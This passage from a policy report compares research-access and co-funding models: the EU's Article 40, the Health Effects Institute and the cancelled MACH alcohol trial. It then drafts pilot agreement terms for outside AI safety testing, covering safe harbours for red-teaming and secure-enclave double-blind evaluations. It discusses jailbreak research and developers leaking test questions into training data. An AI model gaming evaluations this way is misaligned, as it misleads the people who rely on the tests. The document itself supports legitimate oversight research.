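In 2020 King and Persily called on regulators to require companies to share data with independent academics. The European Union has since done so in the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. Article 40 covers "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. These include Facebook, Instagram and X.

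Under Article 40 a public regulator decides who gets data that a platform does not publish. Suppose a Dutch team wants to know how often Instagram recommends extreme dieting posts to teenagers. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The team applies to the national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters (Ireland, in Meta's case). It can also apply through the Dutch regulator, which gives an initial opinion.
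2. The regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections, or the measures that a platform takes against one. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the team qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
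4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator then decides.

This removes several weaknesses of the Facebook arrangements. Meta could not limit applicants to people it already knew and would need a legal reason to refuse data. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law, whereas Social Science One could only complain.

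Researchers could not use this route until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. In autumn 2026 it had existed for about a year, less time than Facebook took to deliver its first full dataset. A separate part of Article 40 gives qualified researchers access to data that are already public. The Commission has begun to enforce that part, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

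Article 40 also does not entitle researchers to run experiments. Had it applied in 2020, a regulator could have ordered Facebook to hand over records of what people saw, but not to give thousands of users a chronological feed. Regulators also cannot easily tell whether a dataset is complete, and the omission of half of Facebook's US users from its data went unnoticed for 19 months.

Article 40 does not apply to AI chatbots as such. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But the article applies to a service only if the Commission designates it. The law more clearly covers a chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, because a platform must assess the risks of its own features.

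Even for a designated chatbot, the article would suit some kinds of safety research much better than others. Researchers could ask for statistics from the company's records, such as how often the chatbot discusses self-harm with teenagers. If they wanted the model's weights, or a version without filters, they would have to persuade the regulator that these count as data, and the company could object that they are trade secrets. Researchers still depend on an agreement with the developer for that kind of access.

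## Vehicle emissions and alcohol: two records from health research

For decades, US agencies and industries have shared the cost of health research on the industries' products. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have funded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that studies how exhaust affects people's health. EPA's latest scientific assessments of four major air pollutants cite 38 HEI reports. Another such arrangement, the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) trial, was funded mostly by drinks companies and was meant to test whether a daily drink protects the heart. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, decided to end the trial in June 2018, about four months after it had begun in earnest.

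Both arrangements had public money, qualified scientists and an organisation between the companies and the researchers. They differed mainly in what the companies could learn and influence before anyone selected a study.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute divides its work between a board and two scientific committees, as its *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains. The sponsors approve the board's members, but no member may be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints independent scientists to a research committee, which selects the studies, and to a review committee, which judges the results.

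HEI first asks its sponsors, scientists, nongovernmental organisations and others which questions need an answer. The research committee then writes a call for proposals, and the sponsors may comment on the draft but have no say after that. Outside experts score the applications, the research committee chooses among the best, and the board approves the choice. While the work is under way, the committee reads progress reports, and outside auditors check any study that involves human subjects or that regulators are likely to use.

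When the scientists finish, they send a full report to the review committee, whose members had no part in choosing the study. This separation is useful because a committee that has spent several million dollars on a project has a reason to see it as a success. The review committee consults further experts, asks for revisions and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report.

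HEI promises to publish in full all the research it funds, along with the underlying data unless they would identify participants. A car maker therefore can't suppress a study because it dislikes the result. Sponsors fund a five-year plan, so a car maker also can't pay only for the studies it expects to like. HEI expected to have started 48 studies across its programmes in the five years to March 2025.

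HEI also takes no positions on policy. It will estimate how many people a pollutant harms but won't recommend a legal limit. This makes it easier for a regulator and the companies it regulates to keep paying for the same research while they argue about the rules.

There is some evidence that the arrangement produces results the industry would not have chosen. In the late 1980s a Health Effects Institute (HEI) study found that carbon monoxide might harm people at levels below the legal limits of the time. By HEI's own account, this prompted car makers to develop exhaust controls that greatly reduced emissions.

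### Why Harvard asked for a second analysis

HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over data. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, published by Dockery, Pope and colleagues in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). Two years later, a study using data from the American Cancer Society (ACS), a charity, found a similar pattern among 552,138 adults in 154 cities. In that study, the difference in death rates was 17% for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

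In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress wanted other scientists to examine the data, and some argued that anything produced with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality and also had rights in the data, as did their institutions.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the two sides resolved their dispute. EPA urged Harvard and the ACS to let others check the data. In April 1997 a Harvard dean wrote to HEI, offering the data and asking it to organise an independent reanalysis. The ACS later made a similar request.

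HEI appointed a panel of experts to oversee the project, excluding anyone who had worked on the original studies. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. A separate advisory board, with members from the oil company Mobil, the United Auto Workers and EPA, commented on the planned analysis.

Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel considered their expertise first and then their conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original scientists, research meant to promote a position on the new limits, or a role in writing EPA's assessment. It recommended a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the board agreed in November 1997.

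In March 1998, eleven months after Harvard's letter, HEI, the panel, the original scientists and Krewski's team signed a memorandum setting the terms for using the data. The original scientists kept ownership of their data, and Krewski's team owned the analyses it produced. HEI had to set up a secure computing facility and, at the end, return or dispose of every copy of the original data. The original scientists had to explain their methods when asked and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

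### What the reanalysis found

A separate audit team compared a sample of the data with the original records. It found a few mistakes in how the researchers had coded or included participants, none of which materially changed the results. The team could not audit the air-quality data behind the ACS study, so Krewski's team built a new set from historical measurements.

The team then repeated the original calculations and tried many alternatives. The table shows what happened to the link between fine particles and deaths.

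| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original method, Six Cities data | 28% higher death rate, against 26% originally |
| Original method, ACS data | 18% higher, against 17% |
| Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status | No material change |
| Letting smoking and body weight vary over time (Six Cities) | Generally no change |
| Allowing for the general fall in pollution during the study (Six Cities) | Much weaker, still statistically significant |
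| Using the newly built air-quality data (ACS) | Essentially the same |
| Adding city-level income, temperature, hospital beds and water hardness (ACS) | Generally no change |
| Adding a city's population change or its sulphur dioxide level (ACS) | Weaker |
| Allowing for similarities between neighbouring cities (ACS) | Weaker, but still present |

The last test addresses a problem that the original studies had not. Neighbouring cities share much of their air, and they may also be similar in diet, work or medical care. A researcher who treats 154 cities as independent pieces of evidence may overestimate both the effect and her certainty about it.

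HEI's reviewers agreed that the data were sound and that the link had survived nearly every possible test. They also published several reservations. The correction for neighbouring cities may have gone too far, because fine particles spread over whole regions and their effect could be counted as a regional difference. Sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths, so more than one pollutant might be responsible, and no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

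The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) says that the reanalysis confirmed the original findings. That is a fair summary of whether the link exists, but it omits how much the estimate shrank in some tests. Readers know about the weaker results because HEI published them, along with the reviewers' doubts and the original scientists' reply.

### Weak points, and a fall in federal money

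The reanalysis gave one more team access to the data, although some critics had wanted the data made public. Anyone who distrusted HEI still had to take that team's word for what the records contained. This was probably the best compromise available with confidential medical information, but it only worked because both sides trusted the same organisation.

Sponsors also have some influence over the agenda of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). They suggest topics, comment on draft calls and decide every five years whether to keep paying. According to its strategic plan, HEI has broadened its scope partly "to respond to sponsor concerns". It also lets sponsors' employees sit on a committee that advises it on new technologies and fuels, though not on the committees that select and review studies. Yochai Benkler's objection to Amazon's fairness programme, that an industry should not frame the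 research on its own effects, therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because EPA, which regulates the industry, has the same opportunities to suggest topics.

This balance depends on both sides continuing to pay. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* says that HEI typically receives balanced funding from EPA and the motor industry, but federal audit records show that its spending of federal money has fallen sharply. HEI spent $5.74 million of federal money in the 2022 financial year, $6 million in 2023 and $4.3 million in 2024, according to ProcurementExpress' *Health Effects Institute*. In the year to June 2025 it spent $1.9 million, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806*, down 68% from two years earlier.

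The records don't include a reason for the fall. They also measure spending rather than awards, so EPA may have awarded money that HEI had not yet spent. But if the companies kept paying as before, they now cover much more than half of the cost. The rules on committees and publication would still apply, but HEI would find it harder to resist a group of sponsors that supplied most of its budget.

In 1986, EPA shared the cost with 24 automobile and engine manufacturers, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. There were 28 companies in 2000, and HEI's 2025 report lists 19. Mergers probably account for some of the decline.

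### The alcohol trial

Observational studies have often found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers. This may be because alcohol protects the heart, or because many non-drinkers gave up alcohol when they became ill. A randomised trial could separate these explanations by assigning some people to drink and others to abstain. The MACH trial planned to do so with nearly 8,000 people around the world, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Those in the alcohol group would have one drink a day.

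The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the part of NIH responsible for the trial, promised $20 million, and private donors were to give another $67.7 million, according to MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question*. On those figures, 77% of the money would have come from the donors, five of the world's largest drinks companies: Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. Their money went through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a nonprofit that raises private funds for the agency.

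From 2013, NIH officials had "early and frequent engagement" with the industry, apparently to persuade it to pay for the trial, according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018). Scientists who later worked on the trial also met the companies and asked for donations. BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"* (2018) reports that officials told executives the trial could provide the "level of evidence necessary" to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet.

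These conversations took place before NIH published a call for proposals. By the time other scientists could apply, some of the people who hoped to run one particular trial had already made the case for it to the sponsors. A team with a different design would have had to persuade reviewers without knowing that the money had been raised for another trial.

The New York Times revealed the meetings in March 2018. NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered an investigation within days, and Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew from the trial in June. On 15 June, a working group of Collins's advisory committee recommended ending the trial, and he agreed. "So many lines have been crossed that people were frankly shocked," he said, according to *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history of the controversy. By then the project had spent $11.8 million of the companies' money, Healio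 (2018) reports.

Carome wrote in *Public Citizen Supports NIH Advisory Panel’s Recommendation to Terminate Ongoing Alcohol Health Study* that senior officials had clearly violated NIH's own ban on asking companies for donations.

### How the design favoured a benefit

The working group also concluded that the contacts with industry appeared to "intentionally bias the framing" of the trial's premise, and it doubted that the trial would adequately measure other consequences of moderate drinking, such as cancer. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018) attributes the end of the funding to the design's lack of credibility.

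An example shows why the choice of outcomes matters. Suppose that in a trial, 4,000 people drink daily and 4,000 abstain, and 272 of the drinkers have a heart attack, 15% fewer than the 320 abstainers who do. That difference of 48 is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual test.

Suppose also that 40 of the abstainers and 48 of the drinkers develop a cancer that alcohol can cause. That is 20% more cases among the drinkers, but a difference of 8 could easily arise by chance. It would take about 60 cases among the drinkers for the increase to be statistically significant. The researchers could therefore accurately report that a daily drink reduced heart attacks and did not significantly increase cancer, and many readers would conclude that drinking was good for them.

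Researchers often build trials around common outcomes, because rare ones require many more participants or a much longer study. The MACH trial also enrolled people with an above-average risk of heart disease, which is a normal way to get an answer sooner. These choices make sense even if nobody intended a misleading result. But the people who made them had told the sponsors what the trial might show, so it was impossible to know what they would have chosen otherwise.

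NIH could have kept the trial and added cancer to its main outcomes, or replaced the companies' money. But it decided that, because of how the trial had begun, the results would be neither "actionable" nor "believable". People might still have believed a finding that alcohol harmed the heart, since it would have gone against the sponsors' interest. But almost nobody who knew the trial's history would have believed a finding of benefit, which the officials had led the companies to hope for.

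The cancellation also deprived the public of evidence about moderate drinking. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* says that a committee later reviewed the subject and reached no conclusion with high certainty, and that such certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial. The officials wanted the trial because the question mattered, but the way they raised the money made it harder for anyone to answer.

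### Why the foundation offered no protection

An intermediary can stop a donor from attaching conditions to a payment, withholding instalments when it dislikes the work, or dealing directly with the scientists it funds. The drinks companies did not need to do any of these things, because they had met the officials and the scientists before paying. They already knew what the trial would investigate and what its supporters hoped to find when the money reached the foundation.

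The trial's internal organisation could not fix this either. It resembled that of other large NIH trials and included the usual protections against conflicts of interest. Those protections apply to how researchers conduct a study and analyse its data, and would not have led anyone to ask why this one concentrated on the heart.

The problem was worse because the money was for a single trial. NIAAA could not afford the trial alone, so its officials had to describe a project that the companies would want to fund. HEI's staff also have to keep their sponsors satisfied, but they ask them to fund a five-year programme of dozens of studies, and they don't yet know who will carry them out.

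HEI's two main funders also have different interests. EPA had based a regulation on the Six Cities study, while many in industry hoped the study's findings were wrong, so each side had a reason to watch for favouritism towards the other. In the alcohol case, the agency's officials and the companies both wanted the trial to go ahead, and nobody involved had a strong reason to object. A public agency's participation is therefore a poor safeguard if the agency wants the same thing as the sponsor.

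The Alignment Project separated donors from proposals better than this in at least one case, because OpenAI announced its grant months after applicants had submitted their proposals. A fund that starts with a company's money could get some of the same protection by keeping its officials and likely applicants from discussing particular studies with the donor.

### What industry funding does on average

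Two cases can't show how often industry money affects results. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined research that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers, 27 of them new since an earlier version. According to its abstract, company-funded studies more often found that the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies to do so, with a range of 58 to 69.

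Conclusions also agreed with results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83 and an interval from 0.70 to 0.98. If the two agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 company-funded ones. This estimate is less certain because it comes from only six papers and the interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

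Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). She and her colleagues list possible causes, including how sponsors frame questions, design studies, analyse data and choose which results to report. They could not explain the difference with the standard checks for bias. One of these is whether a trial assigned patients at random, a check the MACH trial would have passed.

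Companies may test mostly drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even if every trial were honest, so the ratio does not mean that 27% of company-funded findings are false. The review also gives no estimate of how much larger the benefits look in company-funded studies. Nineteen papers addressed this, but their results varied and they reported their data too differently to combine, according to WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

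The review mainly compares manufacturers' studies with other studies, so it does not measure whether a structure like HEI's removes the bias. It gives a good reason to want such a structure in public-private pilots, but the evidence that the structure works comes mostly from HEI's own record.

### Applying the model to AI

HEI has already extended its model to the oil and gas industry. HEI Energy studies people's exposure to pollution from oil and gas production and, like its parent, has separate research and review committees. EPA, the industry and private foundations fund it. An AI institute could adopt the same structure without much difficulty, since little in HEI's rules on selection, review or publication is specific to vehicle exhaust.

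Access is much harder to copy from emissions research. A scientist can buy a car, run its engine on a test stand and measure the exhaust. She can also compare readings from a roadside monitor with public records of deaths. She does not need permission from the manufacturer, which cannot alter the car overnight or take it back because she published something critical.

The developer of a closed model can do both, so even with an excellent research committee, an AI institute could be unable to carry out half of the studies it selected. Social Science One's projects were selected independently, but its researchers still had to wait for Facebook's data.

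The data for HEI's reanalysis of the Six Cities study belonged to a university and a charity, whose reputations would have suffered if they had refused access. They also had good reason to expect that a competent team would vindicate them. The reanalysis therefore does not show that HEI can obtain access whenever it needs it. For most questions about a closed AI model, the records belong to the company under investigation, which may expect the findings to go against it.

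Some AI research is closer to the study of exhaust. To find out whether people who talk to a chatbot every day become lonelier, researchers could recruit several thousand users and non-users and follow them for years, as Dockery and colleagues followed the residents of six cities. Participants could agree to share their conversations, and the study would not need the developer's consent. The researchers would need to record each change of model, much as Krewski's team had to allow for the fall in pollution. An institute modeled on HEI could begin with studies like this and with research on models whose weights are public.

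The institute could do much less to get access to the inside of a closed model. If a study depends on training records or unfiltered versions of the model, the institute needs a firm promise of access from the developer before the research committee selects the study.

An institute also depends more on each sponsor when it has fewer of them. If 19 companies equally shared half of an institute's budget, each would supply 2.6% of the total, and the institute could afford to lose one. If five AI developers equally shared the same half, each would supply 10%. Each developer could also withdraw its model, which the other four could not replace.

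Vehicle makers had another reason to support credible research, because EPA could set binding limits without their cooperation. They were better off with evidence that both sides accepted than with a limit based on studies they distrusted. AI developers have less reason to support such research while agreements such as the White House accord remain voluntary. Government testers that need the developers' consent are also weaker partners than EPA was.

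Finally, HEI's methods are slow. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's letter to publication. That delay was acceptable because particles from burning fuel were still in the air, but a developer will probably replace a chatbot several times in three years. A reanalysis at that pace could still settle whether a widely used safety test measures what it is supposed to measure, but its findings about any particular model would come too late for most of the people who had used it.

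## Writing the agreement for a pilot

Several of the arrangements above had problems over points the partners had not settled. Facebook faced no penalty for delivering its data more than a year late, Apollo Research and OpenAI disagreed about how much access they had agreed on, and applicants to the Alignment Project could not find out in advance whether a funder might restrict their papers. A developer, a funding agency and a group of universities can settle most of these points before anyone applies. Their agreement needs clauses on selection, money, access, results and exit, as well as a promise not to punish researchers for testing. For some studies, the partners will also want hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other.

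### Selection

The partners first have to decide how much say the developer gets over which studies go ahead. A panel of professors without the developer's knowledge of its systems could easily approve an experiment that those systems cannot run or that would expose customers' data. Researchers also need to know that the developer cannot block a study just because the results might embarrass it. NSF dealt with this by showing Amazon no proposals, but Amazon did not have to give anyone access to a model. A developer that does provide access will need to see at least the proposed method of each study.

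A narrow check after merit review can serve both sides:

> The agency will choose projects through an open call and merit review. The developer may object to a chosen project within ten working days, but only on the grounds that the agreed access makes the study technically impossible or that the study would create a specific security risk. The developer will give its reasons in writing and suggest a change that would solve the problem. If the research team disagrees, an independent reviewer will decide within ten working days. The administrator will publish the number of objections, their grounds and their outcomes.

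Proposals should describe the method but leave out the test questions, since a company that saw them could train its model to pass. The independent reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to tell a real obstacle from an excuse, and should not work for any of the parties.

### Money

Researchers need to know that they will not lose their funding over an unwelcome result. The company reasonably worries that it might pay for work that never happens or face a bill that keeps growing. Paying a fixed sum in advance caps the company's cost and assures the teams that their salaries are safe.

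> The developer will pay its full contribution to the agency before the call opens. The agency will pay the universities and return the developer's share of any unspent money at the end. The developer may not reserve its contribution for particular projects or researchers. Model credits will not count towards the cash contribution and will remain valid until the last study ends.

To avoid a repeat of the alcohol trial, agency officials should not discuss particular studies or likely applicants with the developer while they negotiate the sum. If an agency cannot legally hold company money, an independent administrator can hold it.

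### Access

"Deep access" is too vague for a contract. The European Union's code of practice gives examples, though it is not precise either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists among them a model's activations, its written reasoning, the scores it uses to pick each next word, and the version with the fewest safety measures. OpenAI has already given a government tester some access of this kind. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the UK's AISI received prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, test models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. The partners can list items like these for each model in a schedule to the agreement.

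The developer's main concern is protecting its weights, which are expensive to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that governments and companies increasingly treat their protection as a matter of national security. Researchers mainly need to finish a study on the same system they started with. They also need to know about changes around the model, such as a new filter, to avoid a repeat of the election experiment, during which Facebook changed its feed.

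> Before the call opens, the developer will supply the model versions listed in the schedule, with the stated access to each, and the administrator will confirm that they work. The developer will keep these versions available and unchanged for 24 months. It will give 30 days' notice of any change to the filters or instructions around them. It may act at once in a security emergency, but must tell the teams within two working days what it changed. If access starts late or stops, the developer will pay the salaries of the teams that have to wait, and every deadline will move by the length of the delay.

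Keeping an old model running ties up hardware, so a developer may ask to provide access for a shorter period. That period should still include the months after the studies end, because journal reviewers often ask for another test.

### Results

Companies that share confidential material usually want to read a manuscript before publication. US universities commonly allow 30 to 60 days for this, sometimes with an extension for a patent application. A separate custom applies to security flaws. Researchers report the flaw to the company and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company can fix it.

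The 90-day period starts when the team reports a flaw, and the 30-day review starts when it sends the developer its manuscript. Suppose a team reports a flaw on 3 March and sends the manuscript on 15 May. The 90 days end on 1 June and the review ends on 14 June, so the flaw doesn't delay publication. If the team waits and reports the flaw with the manuscript, it cannot publish the details until 13 August. The agreement should therefore require prompt reporting, which also gives the developer more time to protect its users.

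Some existing terms would be unsuitable for a research pilot. Anthropic, for example, requires invited testers of its safeguards to keep the test questions and information about the models confidential, with some exceptions, and reserves the right to use and publish whatever they submit. These terms may be reasonable for people hired to find faults, but a scientist could not publish a proper paper under them.

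> The developer may review each manuscript for 30 days. It may ask the team to remove only information it marked confidential when supplying it, personal data, or technical details of a vulnerability it has not yet fixed. The team may withhold those technical details for up to 90 days after reporting the vulnerability, but may publish the finding itself. If the developer does not reply in time, the team may publish. The team may say that it removed something and explain how this affects its conclusions. The independent reviewer will settle disputes within ten working days.

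Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives Apollo a similar right to explain removals. The pilot agreement should also include two terms that would address problems from the Facebook election study. The first would require the administrator to list every funded project publicly on the day of the award, so that outsiders can see which papers are missing. The second would bar the developer from publishing its own account of a study before the research team does.

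### Exit

A company that cooperates on testing one model may not cooperate on the next. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. Researchers need to know that such a decision will not affect studies already under way.

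A company can promise not to leave the pilot merely because it dislikes the results. But no company will promise to keep a model online if the model turns out to be dangerous or if a government orders its suspension, as happened to Anthropic's Fable 5.

> Any party may withdraw from future rounds with 90 days' notice and a public explanation. Its money stays in the fund, and access continues until the current studies end. If a government order or a serious security risk makes continued access impossible, the developer will offer the closest safe substitute, such as running the team's code on its own machines. Every team keeps its data and its right to publish. If a university withdraws, the researchers may take their grant to another university.

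The promise about money must also bind the agency.

### Safe harbours

A safety test can break a company's terms of use even when the company has paid for the research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) They proposed that developers promise both a legal and a technical safe harbour.

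Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its system in good faith. In the United States, it could otherwise sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. The company also waives the terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

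The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the account, offers a transparent appeal, and restores any account it suspended by mistake. It also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the findings might harm its interests.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. They must not disrupt the service or violate anyone's privacy. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

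Neither promise covers criminal liability, because a company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, since it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

They proposed that developers let trusted outside organisations, such as universities or NAIRR, decide which researchers qualify. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to that organisation. Harrington and Vermeulen report that companies did something comparable for a single event, a public red-teaming contest in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied test versions of their interfaces that let people make forbidden requests without being banned.

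No major developer clearly offers the full protection. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic has a safe harbour for research on security flaws in its infrastructure and code. A June 2026 copy of the policy excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety training) and harmful replies, and gave the company "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. It included an email address for reporting such problems, but no protection for the researchers who report them. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues concluded that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, though they based this on the 2024 review.

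In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to companies, published a standard safe harbour text for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service and to support them if others sue. According to HackerOne, the text lists conduct that may not be protected, such as demanding payment for findings, taking sensitive data or copying a system to build a competitor. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but does not name any AI developer that has adopted the safe harbour.

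Companies find it hard to offer safe harbours to the general public because they cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal. A pilot largely removes this difficulty, since the agency knows who the researchers are and has approved their methods.

> The developer authorises the tests described in each approved proposal and waives any term of use that forbids them. It will not sue or suspend a researcher who follows the testing rules. If an automatic system blocks an account, the developer will restore it within two working days. The independent reviewer will decide whether a researcher has broken the rules.

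### How a secure enclave works

Some tests need secrecy on both sides. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, by accident or on purpose, and the next model will score too well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Without a closed model's weights, outsiders cannot run it themselves, and testing it through its ordinary interface exposes their questions to the company.

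A secure enclave is protected computing hardware that can run a program on data its operator cannot read. The protection comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. A test of a closed model inside an enclave could go as follows:

1. The company and the evaluators agree on the test, and one of them rents a suitable machine from a cloud provider. The party that rents it can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
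2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud provider's staff could remove the memory and still not be able to read it.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, called a hash, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Changing the software in any way changes the hash.
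4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, it knows that a genuine chip is running the agreed software.
5. The company sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluators send in their questions and any scoring code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. It can hide parts of its own code that contain trade secrets, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Adding two tables of numbers is safe, for example, but opening a network connection is not.
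7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed people and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

The evaluators never receive the weights, and the company never receives the questions. Both still have to trust that the software has no serious flaw and that the cloud provider and the chip maker are not colluding against them.

### The trials so far

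*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. They used an Nvidia H100 chip and OpenMined's program PySyft, which manages the exchange of code and approvals. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model with public weights, instead of one of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

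The process worked from start to finish. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, checking and approving. Nobody learned anything about the safety of a commercial model, and neither side had a real secret at stake. The evaluators could also see the model's design, which a company would not normally accept.

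Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial in August 2026. Staff from the audit organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on an H100 GPU in Google's cloud. They used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, which had never shown these prompts to any model. The subjects included weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

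Trask, Messing and colleagues report that both tests ran but give no scores, so the trial shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper supports a weaker claim. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. They also had to rely on Google's own service to sign and verify the report on the enclave's software. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything.

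Google, the company under test, also owned the cloud used for the test. The usual guarantee depends on the cloud provider having no reason to help one side cheat. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and it would have risked a scandal by doing so. Still, a pilot would get better protection for little extra effort if the agency rented the machine from a provider with no stake in the model.

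Running a model in an enclave also doesn't prove that its weights are those of the model customers use. A team could check by asking the public service and the enclave the same few hundred harmless questions and comparing the answers. The answers could also differ because the public service has filters that the enclave may lack, so the schedule should list those filters too.

The same approach might eventually allow some kinds of deep access. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has used PySyft with OpenMined to examine a non-public training dataset. A team could also send in code that measures a model's activations and returns only summary figures, if the developer approved it. But approving each piece of code takes time, so enclaves suit fixed tests much better than open-ended exploration, where a researcher chooses each step after seeing the previous result.

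### A $10 million example

Suppose an agency contributes $6 million and a developer $4 million to a one-year pilot that funds 20 black-box studies and 6 that need deep access.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for black-box studies | 20 × $225,000 | $4.5 million |
| Grants for deep-access studies | 6 × $500,000 | $3.0 million |
| Model use, black-box studies | 20 × $30,000 | $0.6 million |
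| Computing, deep-access studies | 6 × $100,000 | $0.6 million |
| Repeat tests by other teams | 6 × $50,000 | $0.3 million |
| Administration, review, appeals and evaluation | 10% of the fund | $1.0 million |

A black-box grant would cover a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student and some of a professor's time for seven months, plus the university's overheads. At the five cents a reply assumed earlier, $30,000 would buy 600,000 replies, enough for 20 experiments of 30,000 replies each. The developer would get back the $600,000 for black-box model use as ordinary payment, so its real contribution would be closer to $3.4 million.

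| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the call | The parties sign, the money arrives, the administrator tests the models, and the universities accept a standard contract |
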